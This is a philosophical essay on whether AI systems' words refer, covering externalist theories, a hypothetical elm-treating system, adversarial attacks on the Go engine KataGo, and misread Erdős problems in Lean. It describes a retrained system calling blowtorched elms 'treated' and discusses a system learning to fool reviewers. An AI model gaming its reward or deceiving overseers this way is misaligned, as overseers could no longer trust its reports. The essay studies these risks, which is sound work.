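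In Putnam's example, the history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O on Earth rather than to XYZ. H₂O has been present throughout the word's history on Earth, and XYZ hasn't. But that history can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen, because oxygen has also been present whenever anyone has pointed at water.

Ostertag considers whether the missing difference could come from ordinary speakers' deference to chemists, who apply "water" to pure samples of H₂O and not to pure samples of oxygen. However, chemists also ask for a glass of water at lunch. Even in the laboratory, a chemist using a warm water bath to heat a flask will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, while one running an isotope-sensitive experiment will not. Laypeople would have to defer to the chemists' usage only on the right occasions, and someone who has tried to explain reference without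 beliefs or abilities has no obvious way to explain how laypeople do that.

This is close to the qua problem, which the elm system had with its rack of cuttings, and it shows that history alone is not enough. It is less clear that this is a problem for language models in particular. People settled that "water" refers to the liquid and not to one of its elements long before any model read the word. A model that borrows the word only has to preserve that reference. Ostertag could answer that preserving it requires an intention. He accepts that nothing in principle would stop a model's words from referring if models could have such intentions, or if Cappelen and Deutsch were right that reference doesn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

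### Bats, boots and intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Suppose Sita looks up and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes she has seen an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners take her to be talking about the equipment, and on that interpretation her sentence is true. But most people would judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Her intention determines which meaning "bat" has, even when nobody around her could have guessed it.

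Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that this applies to all words, not only ambiguous ones, because any set of sounds or marks could have endlessly many interpretations. "Boot" means footwear in Canada and can also mean part of a car in Britain. A speaker has to pick out one set of conventions, and she does this through her beliefs about what words mean and how others will understand them. These attitudes can be implicit. If Sita's concept of the flying mammal leads her to say "bat", she has the required intention, even if she has never thought about conventions.

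Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for denying that language models have even implicit attitudes of this kind. The program cuts its text into *tokens*, which are common strings of characters and need not be units of meaning. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, give the example of "motionlessness", which the tokeniser for GPT-4 splits into "motion" and "lessness". Each token gets a number, and "bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. The same type of program can also learn from protein structures or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see no way for it to represent that its numbers stand for language. Finally, its training consists of predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens follow which.

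"Bat" starts out with the same *vector*, or list of numbers, in every sentence. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that a modern language model then repeatedly replaces each word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of the words around it. After a few rounds, "bat" next to "cricket" has a different vector from "bat" next to "cave". Mandelkern and Linzen cite experiments on BERT, an earlier language model, in which the vectors for different senses of a word fell into separate clusters. They conclude that a model's words can be disambiguated without appealing to its intentions.

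Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have a deeper argument that does not depend on tokens. It is directed at Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who hold that a model's words get their meaning from human texts because the model is sensitive to whether its output is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members produced the same strings of text as English speakers, a model trained on those strings would end up with the same internal settings and output as one trained on English. The model therefore can't be sensitive to meaning, because it would be the same whichever meanings the words had.

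An externalist should expect this result, because the two models are in the position of Putnam's Oscars, who were alike inside but referred to different liquids. An externalist would expect each model's words to mean what they mean in the community whose texts it learned from. The example doesn't show that the model's words refer to nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people learn so much from meaningless text. They answer that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote it, and so give it an *ersatz* meaning. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot mentions bats, the reader assumes that the word means the animal, because the answer would otherwise be useless. An engineer could read the elm system's reports in the same way and be no worse off. But suppose the system instead operates a machine that injects trees. Then nobody interprets "treatment" before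 the machine acts on the elms. The outcome depends on how the word guides the machine, and the engineer's pretence has no effect on that.

### Whether training can replace an intention

Koch grants, for the sake of argument, that language models have no mental states, but argues that the names they produce still refer. He bases this on the purpose of Kripke's condition. People use names automatically, so requiring an intention for every use would be too strict. Once a speaker has picked up a name, it is enough that she doesn't intend to use it differently, and a program without intentions meets that condition trivially.

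A learner who picks up a name keeps its reference only if their later use continues the earlier one. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives his name to an aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. People continue the earlier use by intending to use the name as the people they learned it from did. Koch says that training does this for a language model, because it produces a program that uses words as they occur in the texts it learned from. Kripke wanted to exclude people who knowingly depart from the established use, which can be done either by requiring an intention or by building a system that doesn't depart from that use. If this works for names, Koch thinks it also works for natural-kind terms such as "elm tree", and for many words for social kinds, including "money" and "point guard".

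An obvious worry is that training only reproduces patterns of words, as a photocopier does, and that this is not enough to preserve reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson meant, since the machine preserves her text, but a language model rearranges what it has read into sentences nobody wrote. Koch's argument requires only the words, not the sentences, to keep their reference. He leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything by using the words, which makes his conclusion easier to defend but less interesting. The same argument seems to imply that the words produced by a phrase-completion program on an old mobile phone refer, since it also continues established uses.

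Training after the first stage is a more serious problem for the elm system. Suppose it has read a library of forestry, and its designers then reward it whenever it writes "treated" about a tree in which a sensor finds no living fungus. It soon writes "treated" about elms that it has killed with a blowtorch. The second stage of training has moved its use of the word away from the foresters' use. Koch acknowledges that someone could train an AI system to depart from human usage, but he relies on the first stage to provide the continuity with that usage that he needs. Either "treated" still has its old reference and the reports are false, or its reference has drifted, as that of "Madagascar" did, and the reports are true but about something else. Koch doesn't say how much retraining it takes to change the reference.

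A model's words might also get their reference from the main source of its information. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the *dominant causal source* of the information a speaker associates with it. Koch suggests that in a language model, statistics about the surrounding words could take the place of that information. Cappelen and Dever proposed something similar for AI systems in general, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye objected that millions of people are called Muhammad. On this view, if most of what a model has read under that name concerns a famous boxer, then a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. A defender could answer that the relevant information is what the model uses in that particular conversation, which would be the customer's bank records.

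### Chatbots, borrowed names and people who refer

Mandelkern and Linzen cite Patrick Butlin as arguing that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for pure language models, a distinction missing from much of this discussion. One reason for the distinction is that the two have different jobs. A program that only continues text succeeds if its continuation is likely, even if what it says about a rash is wrong. But a chatbot that decides which patients need a doctor has to get the rash right, so it benefits from a state that stands for rashes and not just for the word "rash". It also learns about rashes from people who use the word, and it can change its own use when they correct it. Under social externalism, it could then share their concept even though it has no skin.

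Few of the leading systems in 2026 are pure language models in this sense. Companies train them further on people's reactions and use them for tasks that can go right or wrong in the world. The elm system would also have such a task. Its job concerns trees, so it needs states that stand for trees. But unlike a chatbot, it would have nobody to correct it. If a chatbot's "treatment" means the same as ours because the chatbot is ready to follow our corrections, a sealed system could have that readiness only as Burge's patient would have had it if he had died before his doctor replied, without ever being corrected.

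Grindrod thinks many of these arguments apply the wrong kind of theory. Philosophers have separate accounts of what gives a thought its content and what gives a word its meaning, and the debate has mostly asked whether language models meet the conditions for thought. Grindrod doubts they do, but holds that their output can be meaningful because a word's meaning depends on a language that already exists. In Evans's account of naming, producers keep a name in use through their dealings with its bearer, while consumers merely adopt it. Grindrod argues that a language model can be a consumer but not a producer. This fits the elm system as long as the system encounters only kinds of tree that foresters already have words for. If it found an unknown hybrid and had to decide whether to call it an elm, it would be acting as a producer.

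Baggio and Murphy are internalists and object to how the question is framed. They agree that the argument about Peano works for names and perhaps some natural-kind terms, but deny that it extends to the rest of language. "Democracy" and "love" also have a history of uses, but it doesn't lead back to an object anyone could have pointed at. "Here" refers to where the speaker is, and it is unclear where a language model is. Baggio and Murphy hold that, strictly speaking, people, not words, refer to things. Even "lion" refers to nothing until someone uses it in a phrase such as "that lion".

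They still don't want to call a model's statements meaningless. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography referred to nobody, nothing in the biography would be false, and readers would have no public standard for criticising it. They suggest that the characters a model plays, rather than the model itself, might count as members of a linguistic community. Their doubts about which kinds of words keep their reference matter more for tasks. "Elm" may be enough like "Peano" for a history of use to preserve its reference. "Treatment" is more like "democracy", and Koch's extension to words such as "money" helps only if treatments share something, apart from what people want for the patient, that the word can refer to.

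### Inside the model: Rhee's referential profiles

Even if words keep their reference in a model, the model may not be able to use them sensibly. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, a conceptual paper with no experiment, tries to connect reference with sensible use. Rhee thinks philosophers have made reference look too much like a hook between one word and one object. People can tell that someone is referring to Paris because she can distinguish it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections, answer questions about it and carry on a conversation. Rhee calls this organised pattern of use a *referential profile*, and argues that a language model can acquire part of it in numerical form.

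The method is to follow the standard mathematics of training. After reading some text, the model is in an internal state h and gives every possible next token v a score z_v. It turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v | h) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The training error L is large if the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next, y. For each score, the rate at which the error changes is:

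∂L/∂z_v = p(v | h) − 1 if v = y, and p(v | h) otherwise.

In an example with invented numbers, a model is given the text "the beetle carries the fungus to the next" and assigns "elm" a probability of 0.5, "oak" 0.3 and "beech" 0.2. The next word is "elm", so the loss changes with the three words' scores at rates of −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to the sign of its rate, which raises the score for "elm" and lowers the other two. Each occurrence of "elm" therefore also trains the model on the words that could have appeared there but didn't. Over millions of sentences, the model learns which contexts make "elm" more likely than "beech", and that "France" is more likely than "Texas" after a mention of Paris.

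The cuttings in the sealed laboratory needed labelled foils, and text supplies similar contrasts in enormous quantities. But these contrasts are between words, and the equations contain no trees. Rhee agrees that the mathematics doesn't create reference. Any reference the model has is second-hand, because elms affect what people do and say, people's words become training data, and the data shape the model.

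Rhee cites experiments by other researchers as evidence that such profiles exist. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern of activity in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. The tokeniser splits the bridge's name into separate tokens, which the model had evidently recombined. This poses a difficulty for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Other researchers found neurons in BERT whose activity affected whether the model could complete particular facts, such as which country has Paris as its capital.

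These findings concern how a model uses its words. They don't settle what the words refer to, since a model trained on Twin Earth's identical-looking texts would have the same patterns in the same places. They are more informative about restriction. Rhee also describes work from 2026 that found internal patterns for emotion concepts, which researchers could use to steer a model's behaviour. Rhee doesn't infer that the model feels anything. But the training that teaches a model what usually follows "elm" also teaches it how people write when they are frightened, reassured or suspicious, because sentences about elms are often also about feelings.

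### What a filter would have to leave in

It is therefore hard to give a system human words without also giving it material for human models. Text carries the uses that connect "elm" with elms, but it also carries information about the people who wrote it, which the system could use to build the models that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to leave out. If the designers remove the text, they lose the connection. A filter might avoid both problems by keeping technical text and removing whatever describes what people think, want or feel.

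How much the filter could remove depends on which account of reference is right. If a word's history is enough, reference requires very little text, since Luke needed only one sentence, and it was false. A filter that left a single sentence about elms would preserve the reference of "elm", though the system would know almost nothing about elms. On Koch's account, there must be enough text for training to establish a stable use of the word, which a shelf of books on plant pathology would probably provide. But if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a speaker must have some implicit grasp of how others will understand her, and a perfect filter would remove that grasp, leaving the system unable to mean anything by its words.

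Filtered text may well be enough, then, for "elm" to keep its reference, but "treatment" is harder. Foresters fight Dutch elm disease largely by felling infected elms before beetles can carry the fungus to healthy ones, so an article on a successful campaign may describe hundreds of dead trees. The campaign counts as a success because the town wanted to keep the thousands that remained. If the filter removes statements about what people want, the system would read only that crews felled elms, the disease declined, and the programme continued. Those facts are compatible with wanting living elms and also with wanting fewer elms.

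The engineers could let such sentences through or replace them with a physical criterion, such as the number of elms alive after ten years. A filter could instead remove information about what people notice, believe and find convincing, which a system would need to deceive a reviewer. It would exclude novels, advertisements and internet arguments but keep a table of fungicide doses.

Scientific papers are the difficult case, because they look purely technical. To publish one, researchers almost always have to persuade an editor and usually two or three reviewers. They choose which results to put first, how confident to sound and which objections to answer. A system trained to continue such papers learns to produce text that gets past reviewers, even if the papers never mention reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant's independent audit relies on the system not having learned this. Raw laboratory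 records would be safer, but they contain far fewer of the explanations from which a system could learn what the words mean.

No experiment seems to have directly tested whether task words keep their reference when a model learns them from technical text filtered to leave out knowledge of people. In the closest work, researchers filtered text for other purposes. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute trained language models on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. The models did poorly on that subject, even after considerable further training designed to teach it to them, and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They could still use the missing information when a prompt contained it.

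This shows that a filter can remove a topic and leave the rest of a model's abilities largely intact. It is weaker evidence that a filter could remove people, because dangerous biology is a small and fairly separate part of what people write, and people are in nearly all of it. The result with prompts also matters for a restricted system, because a model that has learned to reason about beetles and fungi from text might be able to reason about its overseers too if a careless task description told it enough about them.

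Researchers could test this more directly by training two models of the same size, one on ordinary forestry texts and one on the same texts after filtering. They could ask both models to tell elms from beeches by their descriptions, to say which of several outcomes counts as a treatment, and to predict which of two flawed reports a reviewer would accept. If the filtered model did as well as the other at identifying trees but much worse at predicting the reviewer's choice, the engineers would have a system that could use their words but had little information about how to fool them. Mandelkern and Linzen would probably say that its "elm" referred to elms, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it didn't, whatever the scores were.

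## Go engines: whether a system taught only rules means what players mean by winning

Even a heavily filtered forestry library consists of words people used to talk about trees. A program can learn the board game Go without reading any text, so the only task term it needs, "win", can't inherit a reference from what people wrote. In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. A player captures enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

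### How a Go engine gets its goal

KataGo is a Go engine that plays far better than any human. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that it learns only by playing against itself. A neural network takes in a position and estimates the probability of each possible move and the chance of winning. A search then explores where the moves lead. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the moves the search ranked highest, and its estimates of the chance of winning come closer to the results of the games.

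Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out how engines of this type search. When it is the engine's turn in position x, the search follows the move to whichever next position c has the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimate for c and every later position the search has examined from it. π(c) is the network's probability for the move, S counts the positions examined from x or c onwards, and α sets how much the search favours moves it has hardly tried. The network supplies the estimates during a game. When a line of play reaches the end of the game, a simulator applies a scoring rule and returns the result.

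Only the simulator defines winning in this system. A programmer who swapped its win and loss results would get an engine that was extremely good at losing, and the engine's estimates would predict the simulator's results just as accurately.

KataGo can also play by different rules. During training, the software varied the scoring rule between games and gave the network the current setting as an input. The network therefore estimates the chance of winning under the current game's rules. Its "win" works a little like "here", in that what it refers to depends on the context.

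### Content without a human speaker

A number inside such a program may not be about winning, or about anything. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss a similar puzzle about an invented program, SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550. The bank tells her this means she is a poor credit risk, and she asks what makes it mean that. If the program were a short one that tested whether a number is prime by dividing it by every smaller number, she could answer that kind of question by reading the code. But SmartCredit has about 150,000 connections between its artificial neurons, and she learns nothing by following the calculation through them.

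Cappelen and Dever think she is looking in the wrong place. A banknote's value depends on what people do with it, so examining its threads under a microscope wouldn't explain why it is valuable. Similarly, they look for the score's meaning in its history and surroundings. SmartCredit's programmers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given to millions of earlier applicants.

Cappelen and Dever also think that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings. For example, an externalist might say that a man's visual experience represents a snake partly because recognising snakes helped his ancestors survive, but programs have no ancestors. They propose to remove such human details from the theories and keep the underlying pattern. It is hard to know how much to remove, because if everything human were taken out, the only claim left might be that content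 depends on some relation to the outside world.

To choose between versions, they adapt an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Alex believes he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and concludes that she is honest, brave and patient. She is none of these, but Ceres, who lives in New Zealand, is all three. If the best interpretation were the one that made as many of Alex's beliefs true as possible, his word "she" would refer to Ceres, which is absurd. Williamson suggests that the right interpretation maximises knowledge instead. Alex can know that Bea is in front of him because he sees her, but face-reading gives him no knowledge of anyone.

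Cappelen and Dever focus on the interpreter's knowledge instead of the machine's. They argue that people attribute content to a machine in order to learn something, so the best theory is the one that maximises what the interpreter comes to know. An advantage of this approach is that the machine doesn't have to know anything. It also means that interpreters who want to know different things might have reason to read the same output differently.

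### Contents people cannot express

The discussion so far assumes that people could put the machine's content into words. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that they may not be able to. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data and traffic logs, and picks out a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, or it might fit no category that people have.

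Another of Cappelen and Dever's examples resembles a Go engine. A system that guides the world economy learns partly by playing simulated games, and its outputs stand for probability distributions over sets of strategies. Cappelen and Dever think it could be reasonable to count these distributions as contents if doing so helped to explain how well the system did its job. But they don't accept every such account. Someone who claims that quartz crystals in the upper left corner of a pet rock make it mean "it's snowing" has to explain why crystals should have anything to do with meaning.

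When people can't express something a system means, they might find a human concept close enough to be useful, or learn to use the system's category themselves. Inventing a word isn't enough, because a person who knew only that "gloobish" means "has whatever feature makes the system's red light flash" would be no better able to recognise gloobish things.

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, accepts that there could be languages very unlike ours but thinks that Cappelen and Dever fail to distinguish several kinds of strangeness. Some words would be odd but still ordinary predicates, like Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to green things observed before a certain future date and to blue things not observed before then. A language would be more deeply alien if it had nothing like names or predicates, or if its statements described the world without being true or false. Appearances can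 also mislead. "Mortal senile wise" looks alien but could simply mean that something is mortal, senile and wise, while a machine's fluent English might hide a quite different structure.

Cappelen and Dever treat the knowledge principle as a higher-level explanation of why a particular theory of meaning is correct, and they accept that this explanation will need another above it, and so on without end. Eklund also doubts that the principle plays this role, finds an endless chain of such facts implausible, and suggests that the principle may just be a very general theory of meaning. AI is also not needed to show that existing theories are too narrow. Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that forms by chance, seems to have thoughts despite having no ancestors. A sceptic can more easily say of a machine that talk of its thoughts is only a convenience.

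People wrote the rule that defines a Go engine's "win", and anyone can read that rule, so the engine's "win" is not alien in any of these ways. Its meaning can still differ from what Go players mean by the word.

### One dead stone

The usual scoring rule for computer Go comes from John Tromp and Bill Taylor, in *The game of Go*. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Each player's score is the number of her stones on the board plus the number of empty points that *reach* only her colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points connects it to a stone of that colour.

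Before counting, human players usually agree on which stones are *dead*, meaning that their owner couldn't save them if play went on, and take them off the board.

Suppose that on a 9 by 9 board Black has filled column 5 and White has filled column 6. Black has the 36 points to the left and White the 27 points to the right, but one white stone stands in the middle of Black's area. Both players can see that it is dead. Ignoring *komi*, the points that White normally gets for moving second, the scores are:

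| | Black | White | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players remove the dead stone | 9 stones + 36 points = 45 | 9 stones + 27 points = 36 | Black |
| Tromp-Taylor leaves it | 9 stones + 0 points = 9 | 10 stones + 27 points = 37 | White |

The single stone makes such a difference because the other 35 points on the left are all connected. Each now reaches both a black stone and a white one, so it counts for neither player.

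Black could avoid this by capturing the white stone with four more stones, one on each side. If White passed each time, the score would be 45 to 36 by either method. The two methods therefore give different scores only when a player passes too soon.

### The pass attack

In 2022 Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary took one corner of the board and scattered weak stones through the rest. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary passed too and won under Tromp-Taylor scoring.

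Without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player, and the adversary beat it in 99.9 per cent of games. The adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo, and it lost to human amateurs. When KataGo searched 8 positions per move, the adversary still won 88 per cent of games, provided it could simulate KataGo's search exactly. Wang and colleagues then modified KataGo so that it couldn't pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

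Looking ahead helps because the search averages the values it finds after each move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a win is 1 and a loss is 0, and the network gives the position after KataGo's pass a value of 0.95. If the search then tries a pass by the opponent, the simulator returns 0 and the average for KataGo's pass drops to 0.475. If it tries that reply again, the average falls to about 0.32, and the search begins to favor capturing the stones. A search limited to very few positions may never reach the opponent's pass.

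The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says that KataGo predicts it will probably win and adds that "in a way, it's right", since it could easily have captured most of the adversary's stones. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level go AIs* went further, arguing that KataGo would have won these games under every set of rules that people use. On this view, the engine had done what players care about instead of exploiting a rule that happens to be easy to compute, and its makers deserved congratulations.

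Wang and colleagues argue that this explanation is tempting but wrong. KataGo has optional features that make it pass more like a human player, but they were turned off. It lost under rules that it was set to use and had often played under in training. Those rules remove some dead stones, but only where the surrounding stones are *pass-alive*, which KataGo's rules define as impossible to capture even with unlimited moves in a row. On the 9 by 9 board, White could capture Black's whole wall by filling column 4, which takes at most nine moves. The wall is therefore not pass-alive, so the white stone stays on the board and White wins.

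Another commenter agreed about the rules but doubted that training had taught KataGo about such positions, because they might rarely come up in self-play. That seems the best explanation of the early passes, and it doesn't support the idea that KataGo was playing for a win by human standards. With enough search, KataGo finds that two passes would end the game at once and changes its move. It would have had no reason to do so if it had been playing for a win by human standards, since human players would have awarded it the game anyway.

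### Losing by anyone's rules

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the modified KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary also won 72 per cent of 50 games against unmodified KataGo examining ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

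KataGo plainly lost these games by players' standards. It typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, sometimes until one move before. The pass attack had left open whether KataGo was bad at its task or had a slightly different task from the one people had in mind, but the ring losses were plainly failures at its task.

KataGo's estimates are supposed to match the results of games, and its estimates for these rings didn't. It is therefore simpler to say that KataGo misjudges rings than to say that it applies, without error, an unfamiliar category that covers both safe stones and stones in certain doomed rings. Such a category would be odd in the way "grue" is.

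Correcting the problem has been difficult. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The existing adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against a newer KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the strongest network from the end of 2023. Their adversary beat it in 91 per cent of games when it examined 512 positions per move, by repeatedly getting it to give away two stones, without a ring. This attack was less effective against deeper search.

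The ban on early passing also had a drawback. In some positions, whoever plays next in a certain corner loses stones there, so neither player should play there. In one such position, ordinary KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points. The modified version wasn't allowed to pass, so it had to play in the corner, and White could then win by 25.5 points.

### Which rule, and who decides

KataGo's "win" most plausibly refers to a win under the simulator's scoring rule. Training pushes the network's estimates towards that rule's results, and the search gives up a move when the rule scores it as a loss. Cohnitz and Haukioja's Ann stops calling something "water" when a chemist tells her its formula, and KataGo similarly revises its estimates when the simulator returns a result, but it has no corresponding way to revise them because players disagree. So if KataGo, playing Black under Tromp-Taylor rules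 on a 9 by 9 board, passes and estimates its chance of winning at 95 per cent, it has made a mistake, even though players would say that Black is winning.

Cappelen and Dever's principle gives weight to the interpreter's knowledge, so it seems to allow two readings of KataGo's "95 per cent" on that board. A player reviewing her own game learns something true if she takes the figure to mean that Black is winning as players count it, but comes to believe something false if she takes it as a forecast of what the simulator will return after two passes. Someone running a tournament between programs cares only about the forecast, and needs to recognise that it is wrong. Allowing both readings may be acceptable for the word "win" on a user's screen, which people put there for other people to read. It is less helpful for predicting when the engine will pass, which depends on the network and the simulator,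 whatever anyone takes the number to mean.

What counts as a win for KataGo also depends on its rules setting. Under its territory rules, which imitate Japanese ones, play continues after two passes through two clean-up phases, in which players can capture dead stones without losing points. With this setting, KataGo could pass on the 9 by 9 board, capture the white stone afterwards and win. The person who chooses the setting therefore determines whether passing early loses the game.

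KGS, an online Go server, tells human players who disagree about dead stones under Chinese rules to undo the ending and play the position out. Under Japanese rules, KGS requires them to accept the judgement of a neutral third player. A program could use the first method on its own, since playing on would show whether Black can capture the stone. The second method needs another person, much as Putnam needed someone else to tell him which trees were elms.

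Even Tromp and Taylor, in a comment on their rules, allow players to end the game after two passes by agreeing which stones to remove. Otherwise it ends only after four. Taylor regards the short list of formal rules as the "real" ones, because they are what a computer or a game theorist needs, and attributes the rest to convenience and impatience. A club player might answer that the formal rules are an attempt to write down a game people were already playing.

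Programmers can give an engine a definite goal without telling it anything about people, but they have to choose a rule to stand in for the practice they care about. Similarly, a formal statement can fail to capture the mathematical problem its writer had in mind. KataGo's own games couldn't have shown that its rule differed from what players do, because that rule decided the result of every game.

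## Erdős problems: correct proofs of unintended statements

Go players can object to a computer's scoring rule because people were playing the game before anyone wrote that rule. Mathematics seems different because mathematicians define their terms. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Nobody needs a sample or an expert to settle which numbers are prime, and 7 would still fit the definition if everyone who used the word disappeared. Terms like this should be among the safest to give to a system that knows nothing about people.

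One way to test that expectation is with the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before his death in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023, and by August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. AI systems have since solved many Erdős problems, but they have also produced correct proofs that answer questions Erdős probably didn't mean to ask.

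### What Lean checks

Many of these proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs for a computer to check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician writes a definition (n is even if n = 2m for some whole number m), then the statement, then a proof. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the definitions, from Lean's few axioms, or from results it has already checked.

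If she mistypes the 2 in the definition as a 3, the same argument still works, because the sum of two multiples of three is a multiple of three, and the kernel accepts the proof. The name "even" is only a label to the kernel, so replacing it everywhere with K7 would not change the result.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended question. Software bugs have occasionally undermined even that guarantee. A bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 let through at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that had not passed the kernel's ordinary check.

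In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, subtraction between them stops at 0 (so 2 − 3 = 0), and dividing by 0 gives 0. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but they can change what a familiar-looking statement means. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of Lean statements, includes an example about groups. A group is a set with an operation such as addition, and it has *polynomial growth* if the number of elements within n steps of the starting point never exceeds C·nᵈ, for some fixed C and d. In the whole numbers, starting from 0 and adding or subtracting 1 at each step, one can reach the 2n + 1 numbers from −n to n within n steps. Since 2n + 1 is at most 3n whenever n is at least 1, the whole numbers have polynomial growth, with C = 3 and d = 1.

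An early Lean version of the definition required the inequality to hold for every natural number n, which in Lean includes 0. In zero steps one can reach one number, the starting point, but the right-hand side is 0 for any C and any positive d. If d = 0, the right-hand side is a constant, which 2n + 1 eventually exceeds. The whole numbers therefore don't have polynomial growth under this definition, and only finite groups do. A theorem about "all groups of polynomial growth" proved with it would have applied only to finite groups. The contributors fixed the definition by adding "n > 0", an exception that a mathematician reading a textbook would have made without noticing.

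### Fifty correct answers to other questions

Conventions cause trouble in English too. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its language model Gemini, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Both the problems and Aletheia's answers were in ordinary mathematical English. Its checking step passed 212 answers as possibly correct, and human mathematicians then graded them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that 12 answers were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the problem Erdős had intended.

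The other 50 were valid proofs of something other than the intended problem, and were often trivial. A few of these mismatches came from mistakes on the website or in Erdős's own papers, but most arose because nobody had given Aletheia the conventional definitions that Bloom's site uses. For example, mathematicians use "convolution" for two ways of combining a pair of sequences. The sixth term of an *additive* convolution is found by multiplying terms whose positions add up to 6 and summing the results, while a *Dirichlet* convolution uses terms whose positions multiply to 6. If every term of both sequences is 1, and positions start at 1, the additive answer is 5 (from 1+5, 2+4, 3+3, 4+2 and 5+1) and the Dirichlet answer is 4 (from 1×6, 2×3, 3×2 and 6×1). Both are correct uses of the word, but a proof about one may not prove anything about the other.

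Aletheia was not a restricted system. Its underlying language model had been trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, which surely included both kinds of convolution, so Aletheia had to guess which kind the problem meant. Its results show the effect of leaving conventions out of a problem statement. They are not evidence about what a system trained without any human text would do.

The figures also do not show that four in five Erdős problems are easy to misread. Unintended readings are often much easier than intended ones, so a system that can solve only easy problems will mostly solve misread ones. If 50 of the 700 problems had an easy unintended reading and Aletheia solved all 50, it would have produced these figures by solving only 2 per cent of the other 650. Engineers who gave a restricted system hundreds of tasks and looked only at the ones it completed could expect misread tasks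 to be overrepresented in the same way.

Lean would have settled some of the graders' disagreements. Five mathematicians read one answer to Problem 1051, in which a key step relied on "standard comparison theorems". Four found this acceptable and the fifth found it too loose, and debate didn't resolve the disagreement. Lean's kernel would have required the missing steps, but it would also have accepted a proof about the wrong kind of convolution. Feng and colleagues found that the most laborious part of the project was checking whether correct solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem.

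### 291 corrected statements

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection contains 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Its maintainers call a formal statement a *misformalisation* if it does not faithfully capture the intended mathematical statement. They have corrected 291 misformalisations and sorted them by where the error arose.

| Where the fault arose | Corrections | Example |
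|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | 252 | The definition of polynomial growth that failed at n = 0 |
| A convention the source left unstated | 23 | A question about all large enough N, written as a question about every N |
| The source itself | 16 | "Equal to" in a later paper where an earlier one had "at most" |

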